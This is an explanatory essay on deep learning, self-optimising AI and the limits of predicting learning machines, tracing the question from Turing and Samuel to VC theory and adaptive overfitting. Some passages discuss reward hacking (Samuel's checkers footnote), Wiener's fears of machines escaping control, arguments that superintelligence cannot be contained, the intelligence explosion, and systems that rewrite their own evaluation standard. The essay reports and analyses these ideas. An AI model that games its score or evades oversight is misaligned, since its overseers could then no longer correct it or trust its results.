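# Deep learning, self-optimising machines and how far they can be predicted

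## What a learning machine is, and what it means to predict one

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the steps from input to output. Engineers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Most of the AI systems in wide use today, including chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, are made this way. Some of them now help to change themselves, by generating material for their own further training, altering their own numbers or code while in use, or doing part of the research that leads to the next system. These systems are called self-optimising. People have disagreed since the 1950s about how well anyone can predict what a learning machine will do, and the answer depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict.

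### A written filter and a learned one

Spam filtering shows how a learning machine differs from ordinary software, because programmers have done it both ways. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on hand-written rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, but also wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. A filter of this sort is a fixed program, meaning that people wrote its instructions and they do not change in use. If it blocks a letter from a friend, someone can find the line responsible and delete it. But Graham found the last few percent of spam hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

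He then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones and had the computer count how often each word occurred in each pile. From these counts it calculated the probability that a message containing a given word is spam. To classify a new message, the program combines the fifteen word probabilities furthest from one half and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9. On Graham's own mail, this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. One of its best indicators was a string nobody had put on a list, "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page.

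A person can still read Graham's table of probabilities, but later filters can't be read in this way. In *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026) trained a network with 86 million adjustable numbers to predict whether a phone carrier would flag an outgoing text message as spam. They trained it on 34,992 messages, and it was right on 83.4% of 8,749 others. (The task differs from Graham's, so the two success rates can't be compared.) Nobody chose any of the 86 million numbers, and no table lists what each word contributes, because that depends on the words around it. If this filter flags an appointment reminder, nobody can correct it by deleting a line.

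### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The formula behind such a filter is a neural network. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear step. A common choice for that step is to replace negative sums by zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear step, stacked layers would compute only weighted sums, which a single layer could do. The weights w and constants b are the network's parameters. Text also enters the network as numbers, after a program has cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In networks for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into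 patterns such as faces. These features arise in training, without engineers specifying them.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and the usual way to lower it is gradient descent: shift every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss, then do it again. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a whole deep learning system by four components, namely the network, the data, the loss and the update rule. In its simplest form the update rule is

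θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the set of all the parameters, L is the loss, and t is the step number. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its output is w times the input. The only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new value is w = 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A learning rate of 0.3 would have raised w to 5.8 and the loss to 31.36. Real training does the same for millions or billions of parameters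 at once, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation, a method that works backward from the last layer to the first, computes all those slopes efficiently.

The aim of training is generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A low loss on the training examples is not enough, since a program could achieve it by storing the answers. Engineers therefore set some examples aside as test data and measure the network on those. Training and test data normally come from one source, the training distribution, and the test score estimates how the network will do on further cases from that source. The accuracy of this estimate depends partly on how the examples are divided. Zeynalov and Mammadli divided their messages at random, and they warn that near-copies from the same sender can end up in both the training and test data and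 inflate the score. They recommend also training on the earlier messages and testing on the later ones, which would avoid some of this, but they have not yet done so.

### From base model to agent

Developers usually adapt a large network that has already been trained to each new task, rather than training one from scratch. The first round of training, called pretraining, is long and uses broad data. A language model mostly learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad but unfocused abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it for a shorter time on selected examples to encourage particular behaviour. Zeynalov and Mammadli made the text-message filter this way, fine-tuning a network already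 pretrained on general text with three passes over their own messages.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and those that score well become more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. No one supplies the correct action. Each update uses the system's own attempts as examples, so the training data depend on what the system has already learned.

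On its own, a trained model only turns inputs into outputs. Developers turn it into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, by surrounding it with a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts, memory and tools that let it search the web, run programs and see the results.

### A frozen network is a fixed program

Once training stops and the parameters no longer change, a network is a fixed program in the same sense as Graham's rules. It performs a set sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps.

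Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* how a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. At each step the network computes a score for every possible next token, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure draws one token. In their toy example, a customer-service agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking for clarification and 1.9% of refusing. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed, so the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic produce the same text every time.

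The condition about arithmetic matters in practice. In tests for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers removed the random draw by always taking the most probable token. They sent a language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen. After the engineers made the order independent of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test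 the stricter arithmetic took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. The problem persists in ordinary use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) treats it as large enough to upset benchmark results.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that agents magnify such differences, because one changed token can lead to a different database query, which changes everything after it. Web pages and databases can also change between two runs, in which case the second run has different input.

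A frozen network is "hard to predict" in the sense that it is hard to foresee what it will do without running it. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value, and they attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the whole rather than to any opacity. Running the network shows what it does with one input, but nobody can run it on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just twenty tokens. Any general claim about a model's behaviour therefore rests on a sample, plus some reason to think that the remaining cases resemble it.

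### Four things one may want to predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a definition that makes this more exact. It measures unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster can reach, given a class of forecasters and a budget:

Q = min E[ S(p̂, v) ], with the minimum over all forecasters p̂ in the class F_b

The outcome v might be whether an answer is correct or safe, S is a penalty that grows as the forecast departs from the outcome, and b is the budget of data and computation. If everything that affects the outcome is deterministic and known, and the budget is unlimited, Q is zero, which matches the point about frozen networks. With a real budget, Q depends on what is being predicted. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One does badly on winding roads, so a passenger who knows the route can predict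 quite well how a given trip will go. For another, no simple formula based on the road and the fog captures the pattern of failures, so a passenger would find them much harder to predict.

The paper also distinguishes single cases from averages, the near future from the distant future, and existing systems from hypothetical ones. Distinctions like these give four targets of prediction for learning machines.

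The average score on familiar data is the easiest to predict. If the 8,749 test messages were drawn independently from one source, we could use them to estimate the text-message filter's success rate on further messages from that source to within about one percentage point, but not to tell which messages it will get wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company would like to know beforehand what abilities the money will buy. Because the new model does not exist yet, the company cannot test it and must extrapolate from smaller or older models.

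Predicting behaviour in new situations means predicting how an existing system will handle inputs unlike those in its training distribution. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. Graham expected it from the start, since spammers change their wording once filters begin to work. Testing a filter on a larger sample of old spam helps little, because old spam may no longer represent the spam the filter will receive.

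The last target is what a system will be after it has changed itself, which combines the other difficulties. In principle, the starting weights, the update rule, the seeds and the full list of future inputs would determine the result, but nobody has that list, and some of it depends on what the system does in the meantime. This happens to a small extent even with the text-message filter. The company's production system holds back some messages, which then never receive a carrier's verdict, so which messages it holds affects which labelled examples exist for training its replacement.

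### Degrees of self-optimisation

How serious this last difficulty is depends on how much a system changes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different things. They sort the work by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. Drawing on the first criterion, one can distinguish five degrees of change.

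| Degree | What changes | How far earlier tests still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after training | Nothing, until the developers issue an update | Fully, for the kinds of input tested |
| Makes its own training data | The parameters, in a later round of training | To the version before that round |
| Keeps changing its weights in use | The parameters, during a session or a single request | To the starting point |
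| Rewrites its own code | The scaffold, and in some cases the training code | To the model inside, if its weights stay the same |
| Helps to build its successor | A new system takes the old one's place | Only by extrapolation |

The degrees do not follow a strict order. A model whose parameters are fixed can write code for its successor, and one agent may both retrain on its own output and edit its own prompts. How easily a person can follow a change also depends on where it is made. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides its field into updates to the model and updates to the scaffold. A person can read a revised prompt or program line by line, as with Graham's rules, whereas a revised set of weights is another list of millions of numbers. Reading the scaffold does not make the network it calls any easier to predict.

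Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. How far people can follow such a loop depends heavily on how changes are checked. In some set-ups a person reviews every change. In others an automatic test accepts or rejects changes while people audit the results, and in a few nobody reviews anything. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the work they surveyed in the second group, where the system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. A forecaster then knows what the changes are being selected for, even without knowing what they will be. If the system may also rewrite the standard, the forecaster loses that knowledge. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for this case.

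## 1950–1966: the first learning programs and the dispute over surprise

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, but never finished it. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this is true of every computer, it seems that whoever gives the orders should be able to predict the result. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated her remark as an objection to the idea of thinking machines, and he began his reply with ordinary programs.

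Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he hurried his calculations of what to expect and took risks. People who think a machine can't surprise anyone, he argued, falsely assume that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had also put a small, fixed program on the Manchester computer and knew every instruction in it. The program used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

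Turing estimated that about sixty people, working for fifty years and discarding none of their work, might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead, and then educating it. The machine would become more likely to repeat actions that came just before a reward, and less likely to repeat those that came just before a punishment. Since a single reward carries very little information, the teacher would also need to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

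Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Lovelace's remark does not allow for this combination. Turing noted that in ordinary computing the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine gives up that picture and relies on experience with the machine and with earlier ones of the same design.

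### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built the best-known early learning program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than its programmer. He did not use a neural network, because the networks people could build then were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He wrote the program's structure by hand and let the machine set some of the numbers in it.

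The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, and went further along any line where a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty moves. It then gave each final position a score:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures a feature of the position, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each c is a weight. The program worked backward from the resulting scores, assuming that it would always pick the highest available score and its opponent the lowest. If one move allowed replies worth +7 and −20 and another allowed replies worth +3 and +4, the program chose the second, because its worst outcome was +3.

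The program used its own search to correct its weights, since Samuel did not know the right ones and nobody labelled positions as good or bad. A score that takes the next few moves into account is usually more reliable than one that doesn't. The program therefore saved its score for each position and, on its next turn, compared it with the score that looking ahead gave for the new position. If the saved score was +4 and the new one was +9, the difference, which Samuel called delta, was +5, and the earlier position was probably better than the formula had indicated. Features that had counted in its favour should then get more weight, and features that had counted against it should get less. The program made these changes indirectly, by tracking how often the sign of each term agreed with the sign of delta. It also replaced uninformative terms with others from a reserve list of 22.

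The program practised by playing against itself, an approach that other developers took much further after 2016. One side, Alpha, changed its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost about three games, the program treated this as a sign that Alpha's changes were not improving its play and set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

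In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor at the start, but by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Learning was erratic, with at least 20 different terms holding the largest weight at one time or another. After several repairs, Alpha won 18 games in a second series, lost 4 and drew 6. These results come mostly from the program's games with itself. Samuel claimed that the program could outplay him, but he gave no scores for games between them. He did not claim that it had mastered checkers, and in his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the improved program still could not beat checkers masters.

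Samuel also tested a version that learned by rote, storing some 53,000 positions with their scores. It played good openings, where the same positions keep coming up, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game would take at least twenty times as many stored positions. The version with adjustable weights soon played a good middle game, in positions that were new to it, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

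Samuel set the piece-advantage term so that the program could not change it. If the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces and get better at losing them with practice. In a footnote he pointed out a less obvious danger. The program adjusted its scoring formula to make its present scores agree with its later ones, and a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would achieve this perfectly but be useless for play. The fixed piece term prevented this. Researchers now call such an outcome reward hacking, meaning that a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

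### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Citing checkers programs as evidence, Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but argued that machines work much faster than people can think, and that understanding a machine after it has finished is too late to prevent any harm.

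Wiener was also concerned about the goals people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener thought it likely that armies would train machines to make decisions in a nuclear war. Such machines would have to learn from war games, because data from a real war would come too late, and by then the weapons would have changed. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He therefore argued that people had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

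Samuel answered in *Science* that September. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

The two men disagreed less about the machinery than this suggests. In a 1949 newspaper draft quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked of them rather than what people ought to have asked. That fear makes sense only if machines follow instructions. Samuel's account of the mechanism still holds, and it also covers modern training, where the data and an update rule written by engineers determine each change to the weights. His account of intentions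 is harder to accept, even for his own program. An early version compared scores calculated with old weights to scores calculated with new ones, and its weights swung back and forth. The program was doing exactly what Samuel had specified, but he had not intended the result and had to find the cause and change the code.

Wiener read too much into checkers. He wrote that programs able to beat their programmer "most definitely escape" from the programmer's completely effective control. But Samuel could stop his program, restore earlier weights or rewrite it, however well it played. Wiener's points about speed and purpose don't depend on this example, and they have held up better. Samuel never accepted them. In comments he drafted on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and thought computers had done a great deal of good. He also noted that computers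 were by then used mainly to store and process information. Those computers were quite different from the learning machines Wiener had warned about.

### Ashby's argument that the law never changes

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a program doesn't become unpredictable in principle just because it rewrites its own rules. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) denied that any machine can change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that leads from its present state to its next one. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the reasoning. If the rule seems to vary with the state, we have described it wrongly, and a fuller rule that includes the variation stays the same throughout. If the rule varies with some outside input, the system isn't changing itself. And if we count the source of the input as part of the system,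 the larger system again has one unchanging rule.

In symbols, let p be a program that can rewrite itself and d the data it works on. Both may change at every step, but together they form a single state s = (p, d), and

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ)

where x is whatever arrives from outside. F is the fixed way in which the computer carries out instructions, including instructions to alter p. A self-modifying program is therefore a fixed program with a larger state. Samuel's learning routine never changed during a run, and the weights it adjusted were part of the state. In gradient descent the parameters θ have the same role.

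Ashby allowed that part of a machine can look self-organising. Berrisford (2017) quotes him in *More on self-organisation varieties* as saying that this happens when a machine S is coupled to another machine that changes it, and that S then organises itself only "within the whole". Turing had already dealt with the same puzzle in 1950. He wrote that the rules that learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind" than the rules of operation, and compared the case to the Constitution of the United States.

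Shalizi doubts that most people use "self-organisation" in Ashby's sense, and Ashby's argument does depend on his definition. The argument is still correct, and it rules out a changing law as the reason self-changing systems are hard to predict. The law of such a system is fixed, and its engineers may know it completely.

Part of the difficulty of prediction comes from the inputs x. Samuel found that bad play by opponents often misled his program into changing its weights the wrong way, so anyone forecasting its weights would have had to forecast its opponents' play too. The state can also take very many values, since there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from Samuel's list of 38, before setting any weights. Even someone who knew all the inputs might have no quicker way to find the result than to run the system, as with a frozen network.

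### Rice's theorem

Some questions about programs have no general method for answering them. In 1936 Turing proved this for the question of whether a program will ever stop. If some program could always answer that question correctly, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The first program would then be wrong about the second, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

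In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof turns any such checker into a solution of Turing's problem. Suppose a checker exists for some property P. A program that runs forever on every input either has P or lacks it. Assume that it lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property), and choose some program Y that has P. To find out whether a program T stops on an input x, write a new program Q that does the following with any input it receives:

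1. Run T on x and ignore the result.
2. Run Y on the input that Q received.

If T stops, Q gives the same outputs as Y and so has P. If T never stops, Q never reaches the second step, and it lacks P like every program that runs forever. We could therefore use the checker on Q to decide whether T stops on x. No program can decide this for every T and x, so the checker cannot exist.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They considered a program that first runs T on x and then harms people. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm would again solve Turing's problem, so they concluded that no such checker is possible. They added that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who includes Rice's theorem among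 the limits on controlling AI, argues differently in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He reasons that anyone who could predict every decision of a more intelligent system could make the same decisions, and would then be just as intelligent.

Rice's theorem applies equally to spreadsheets and payroll software, which is the trouble with using it in this way. It rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on all possible programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program which doubles its input never turns a whole number into an odd one. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a much harder proof, that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Engineers also don't have to run the program that Alfonseca and colleagues constructed. They can write programs in restricted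 forms that are easier to prove things about, or use a cautious checker that rejects whatever it can't verify. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to one pass through a frozen network, because the pass always stops after a set number of steps. Such a network is still hard to verify because it has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. An agent that can write and run its own programs comes closer to the case Rice described. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and "does not harm people" is much harder to state exactly than the specification of an operating system.

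Yampolskiy's argument doesn't have these problems, but it concludes only that predicting every decision is impossible. Samuel could have expected to lose to his trained program without being able to predict its moves. If he could have predicted them all, he would have played as well as it did.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1950 Turing wondered whether a machine could develop ideas without further help. He compared most minds to a pile of uranium below the critical size, where the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away. An idea put to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a pile above that size the disturbance keeps growing, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" too.

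I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", leaving human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and that it would probably need a very large artificial neural network.

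The date was wrong, and Turing's comparison helps to locate a gap in the argument. Good's definition implies that the machine can design a better machine, but not that the improvements continue at the same rate, since each may be harder to find than the last. Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes possible another of size r, which makes possible one of size r², and so on. If r is one half, the improvements never add up to more than 2. If r is 1.5, the tenth is about 38 times the size of the first. Good didn't estimate anything like r, and there was little to base an estimate on until AI systems began to do AI research themselves.

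## 1971–2017: a guarantee for learning, and the networks that broke it

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for judging programs by their code. People can also judge a program by its answers on a sample of cases, and statistics offers a guarantee for this approach. The classical guarantee covers one event at a time. Over many independent trials, the share in which the event happens approaches its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) noted that many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample, and they worked out when this is safe. The two Soviet mathematicians had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before publishing the proofs.

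Machine learning is an application of this kind, because each candidate model has its own event, which is that the model gets a case wrong. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the resulting field, statistical learning theory, with the example of a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness whether another one is good. The theory assumes that the tasted mangoes and future ones are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The assumption excludes distribution shift, such as a change of supplier.

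### A guarantee for a finite set of models

Suppose that someone fixes a single model before collecting any examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that its error on n examples is misleading by ε or more:

P( |training error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this chance is at most 1.3%.

But a learner tries many models and keeps the one that fits best, and a good fit may be luck. If a million models answer yes-or-no questions at random, the chance that at least one of them gets all twenty training examples right is about 61%. Such a model would have a training error of zero but a true error of one half.

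To allow for this, we can make the chance of a misleading result so small for each model that it stays small for all of them together. Let H be the set of candidate models and |H| their number. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

P( at least one model in H is off by ε or more ) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2ε²n)

If we want the right-hand side to be no greater than some small number δ, we can solve for the number of examples:

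n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

For a million models, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 3,800 examples are enough, which is the logarithm of 200 million (about 19.1) divided by 0.005. There is then at least a 99% chance that the training errors of all million models lie within five percentage points of their true errors. The guarantee covers every model, so it holds however the learner chooses among them.

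The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so going from a million models to a trillion raises it from 3,800 to about 6,600. Greater precision requires a larger increase. Halving ε for the original million models raises the number of examples to about 15,300.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, brought computing time into the theory. He described learning as "knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming" and required that the number of steps it takes grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A guarantee is of little use if finding the best model takes too long. Valiant thought this requirement seriously limited what machines can learn, but he showed that they can still learn some interesting classes of concepts. Researchers later named his approach "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The "probably"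 corresponds to δ and the "approximately" to ε.

### Counting labellings instead of models

The formula fails for the mango shopper if the candidate models are all the straight lines on a chart of colour against softness, with good mangoes on one side and bad on the other, because there are infinitely many lines. But many of them divide a given collection of mangoes in the same way. A straight line can split 100 mangoes into good and bad in at most 9,902 of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ conceivable ways.

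Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labellings instead of models. As the lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* explain, their bound uses the largest number of different labellings that the set of models can produce on 2n points. It uses 2n points because the proof compares the n training examples with an imaginary second sample of the same size.

Whether this number stays manageable depends on what researchers now call the VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of points that the models can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a chart, it is three. If three mangoes don't lie in a row, a line can produce any of the eight possible labellings. With four mangoes, at least one labelling is always impossible. If they form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Each added point doubles the number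 of labellings up to the VC dimension, after which the number grows much more slowly.

The central theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues state it, is that a set of models has a guarantee of this kind, valid for every possible source of cases, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the VC dimension to Valiant's theory in work first presented in 1986. For neural networks, the dimension is related to the number of weights, but the number of parameters can be a misleading guide to the dimension. For example, a wave whose only parameter is its frequency can separate arbitrarily large collections of suitably placed points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

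The guarantee limits only the difference between the training error and the true error. If no straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones, even the best line will have a high true error, but the shopper will be able to tell because its training error will also be high. A richer set of curves might contain a better model but would need more examples. Vapnik handled this trade-off by minimising the training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of the set a model belongs to. Pushing a learner toward simpler models in this way is called regularisation. By this reasoning, a very flexible model that fits its training data perfectly may still have a high true error.

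### Why every learner needs a bias

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a theorem, now called a no-free-lunch theorem, showing that no learner is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. Suppose there are eight possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner is given the answers to five. The other three answers can combine in eight ways. For each of the three, half of those combinations agree with the learner's prediction. Averaged over all eight combinations, every learner therefore gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, including one that predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

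Real problems are not an even mixture of all conceivable ones. Two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing, so a learner that gives similar answers to similar inputs will do well on photographs and badly on problems where this pattern fails. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one solution over others that fit the data equally well, such as a restriction to straight lines. By Wolpert's theorem, a learner without an inductive bias cannot beat guessing.

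The two theorems are consistent. If the answers are coin flips and the set of models is small, no model will fit the training examples well, and the training error and true error will both be close to one half. The guarantee holds, although the learner has learned nothing. If the set is rich enough to fit coin flips perfectly, the training error can be zero while the true error is one half, so no useful guarantee is possible.

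### One finished model and a fresh test set

A much simpler guarantee applies to a model that has stopped changing. If someone fixes the model before collecting test cases, there is only one candidate, so |H| is 1. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,060 cases. This number does not depend on how many parameters the model has or on anyone knowing why it works, so it is the same for Graham's table of word probabilities and for a network with a trillion weights. As with the text-message filter, the result covers only the average score on cases from the same source.

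If a company compares 1,000 finished models on one test set, the best score may again be partly luck. With |H| = 1,000, the formula gives a required test set of about 2,440 cases. This calculation holds only if all 1,000 models are fixed before anyone sees a test score, but in practice engineers usually look at the scores and then build the next model.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied this practice, in which each new question about a data set depends on earlier answers. They cite competitions run by the company Kaggle as evidence of the danger. Entrants submit models, see their scores on a hidden test set and submit improved versions. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused hidden set, and by comparing the scores they often find that the entries had become fitted to the first.

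In a simulation for *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same researchers measured how far a test score can drift from the true accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier by adding together the 500 with the strongest training correlations. A typical surviving attribute, used alone, would by luck have been right on about 50.6% of the test cases, and combining 500 of them raised the test score to over 63%. If the classifier had been fixed in advance, 10,000 test cases would have measured its accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points, with 99% confidence.

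The formula fails here because the analyst's final classifier depends on the test data. To repair it, we would have to count every classifier the analyst might have built if the answers had been different. Suppose a program builds 1,000 models in sequence and learns only whether each one beat the best score so far. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each may lead to different models. Dwork and colleagues count this way in one of their proofs. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in place of 1,000, the formula gives about 140,000 cases instead of 2,440. Collecting a fresh test set for every model would also be safe, but would take about 2.4 million cases in all.

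A self-optimising system that scores each new version of itself on the same test set, and uses the score to build the next version, has the same problem as this analyst. So do developers who select agents by benchmark score. Such a process selects for whatever raises the score, which can include luck with the particular test cases. Each finished version may be an ordinary fixed program, but the test cases are no longer fresh when it is scored on them.

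Revealing less about the test set helps. If at most ten of the 1,000 models beat the previous best, there are far fewer possible sequences of answers, and about 12,700 cases are enough. Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the test set. It compares a model's training score with its test score. When the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. When they differ too much, it returns the test score with some random noise added, and after a set number of these disagreements it stops answering. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the truth. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

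These repairs have limits. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient program can correctly answer many more than n² questions from n cases when each question may depend on the earlier answers. They allow that ordinary analysts may do much less damage than in this worst case, where the analyst is trying to be misled.

### Networks too large for the theory

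In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had about 60 million parameters. Its five best guesses included the right category for 83.6% of the test images, and larger networks soon did better.

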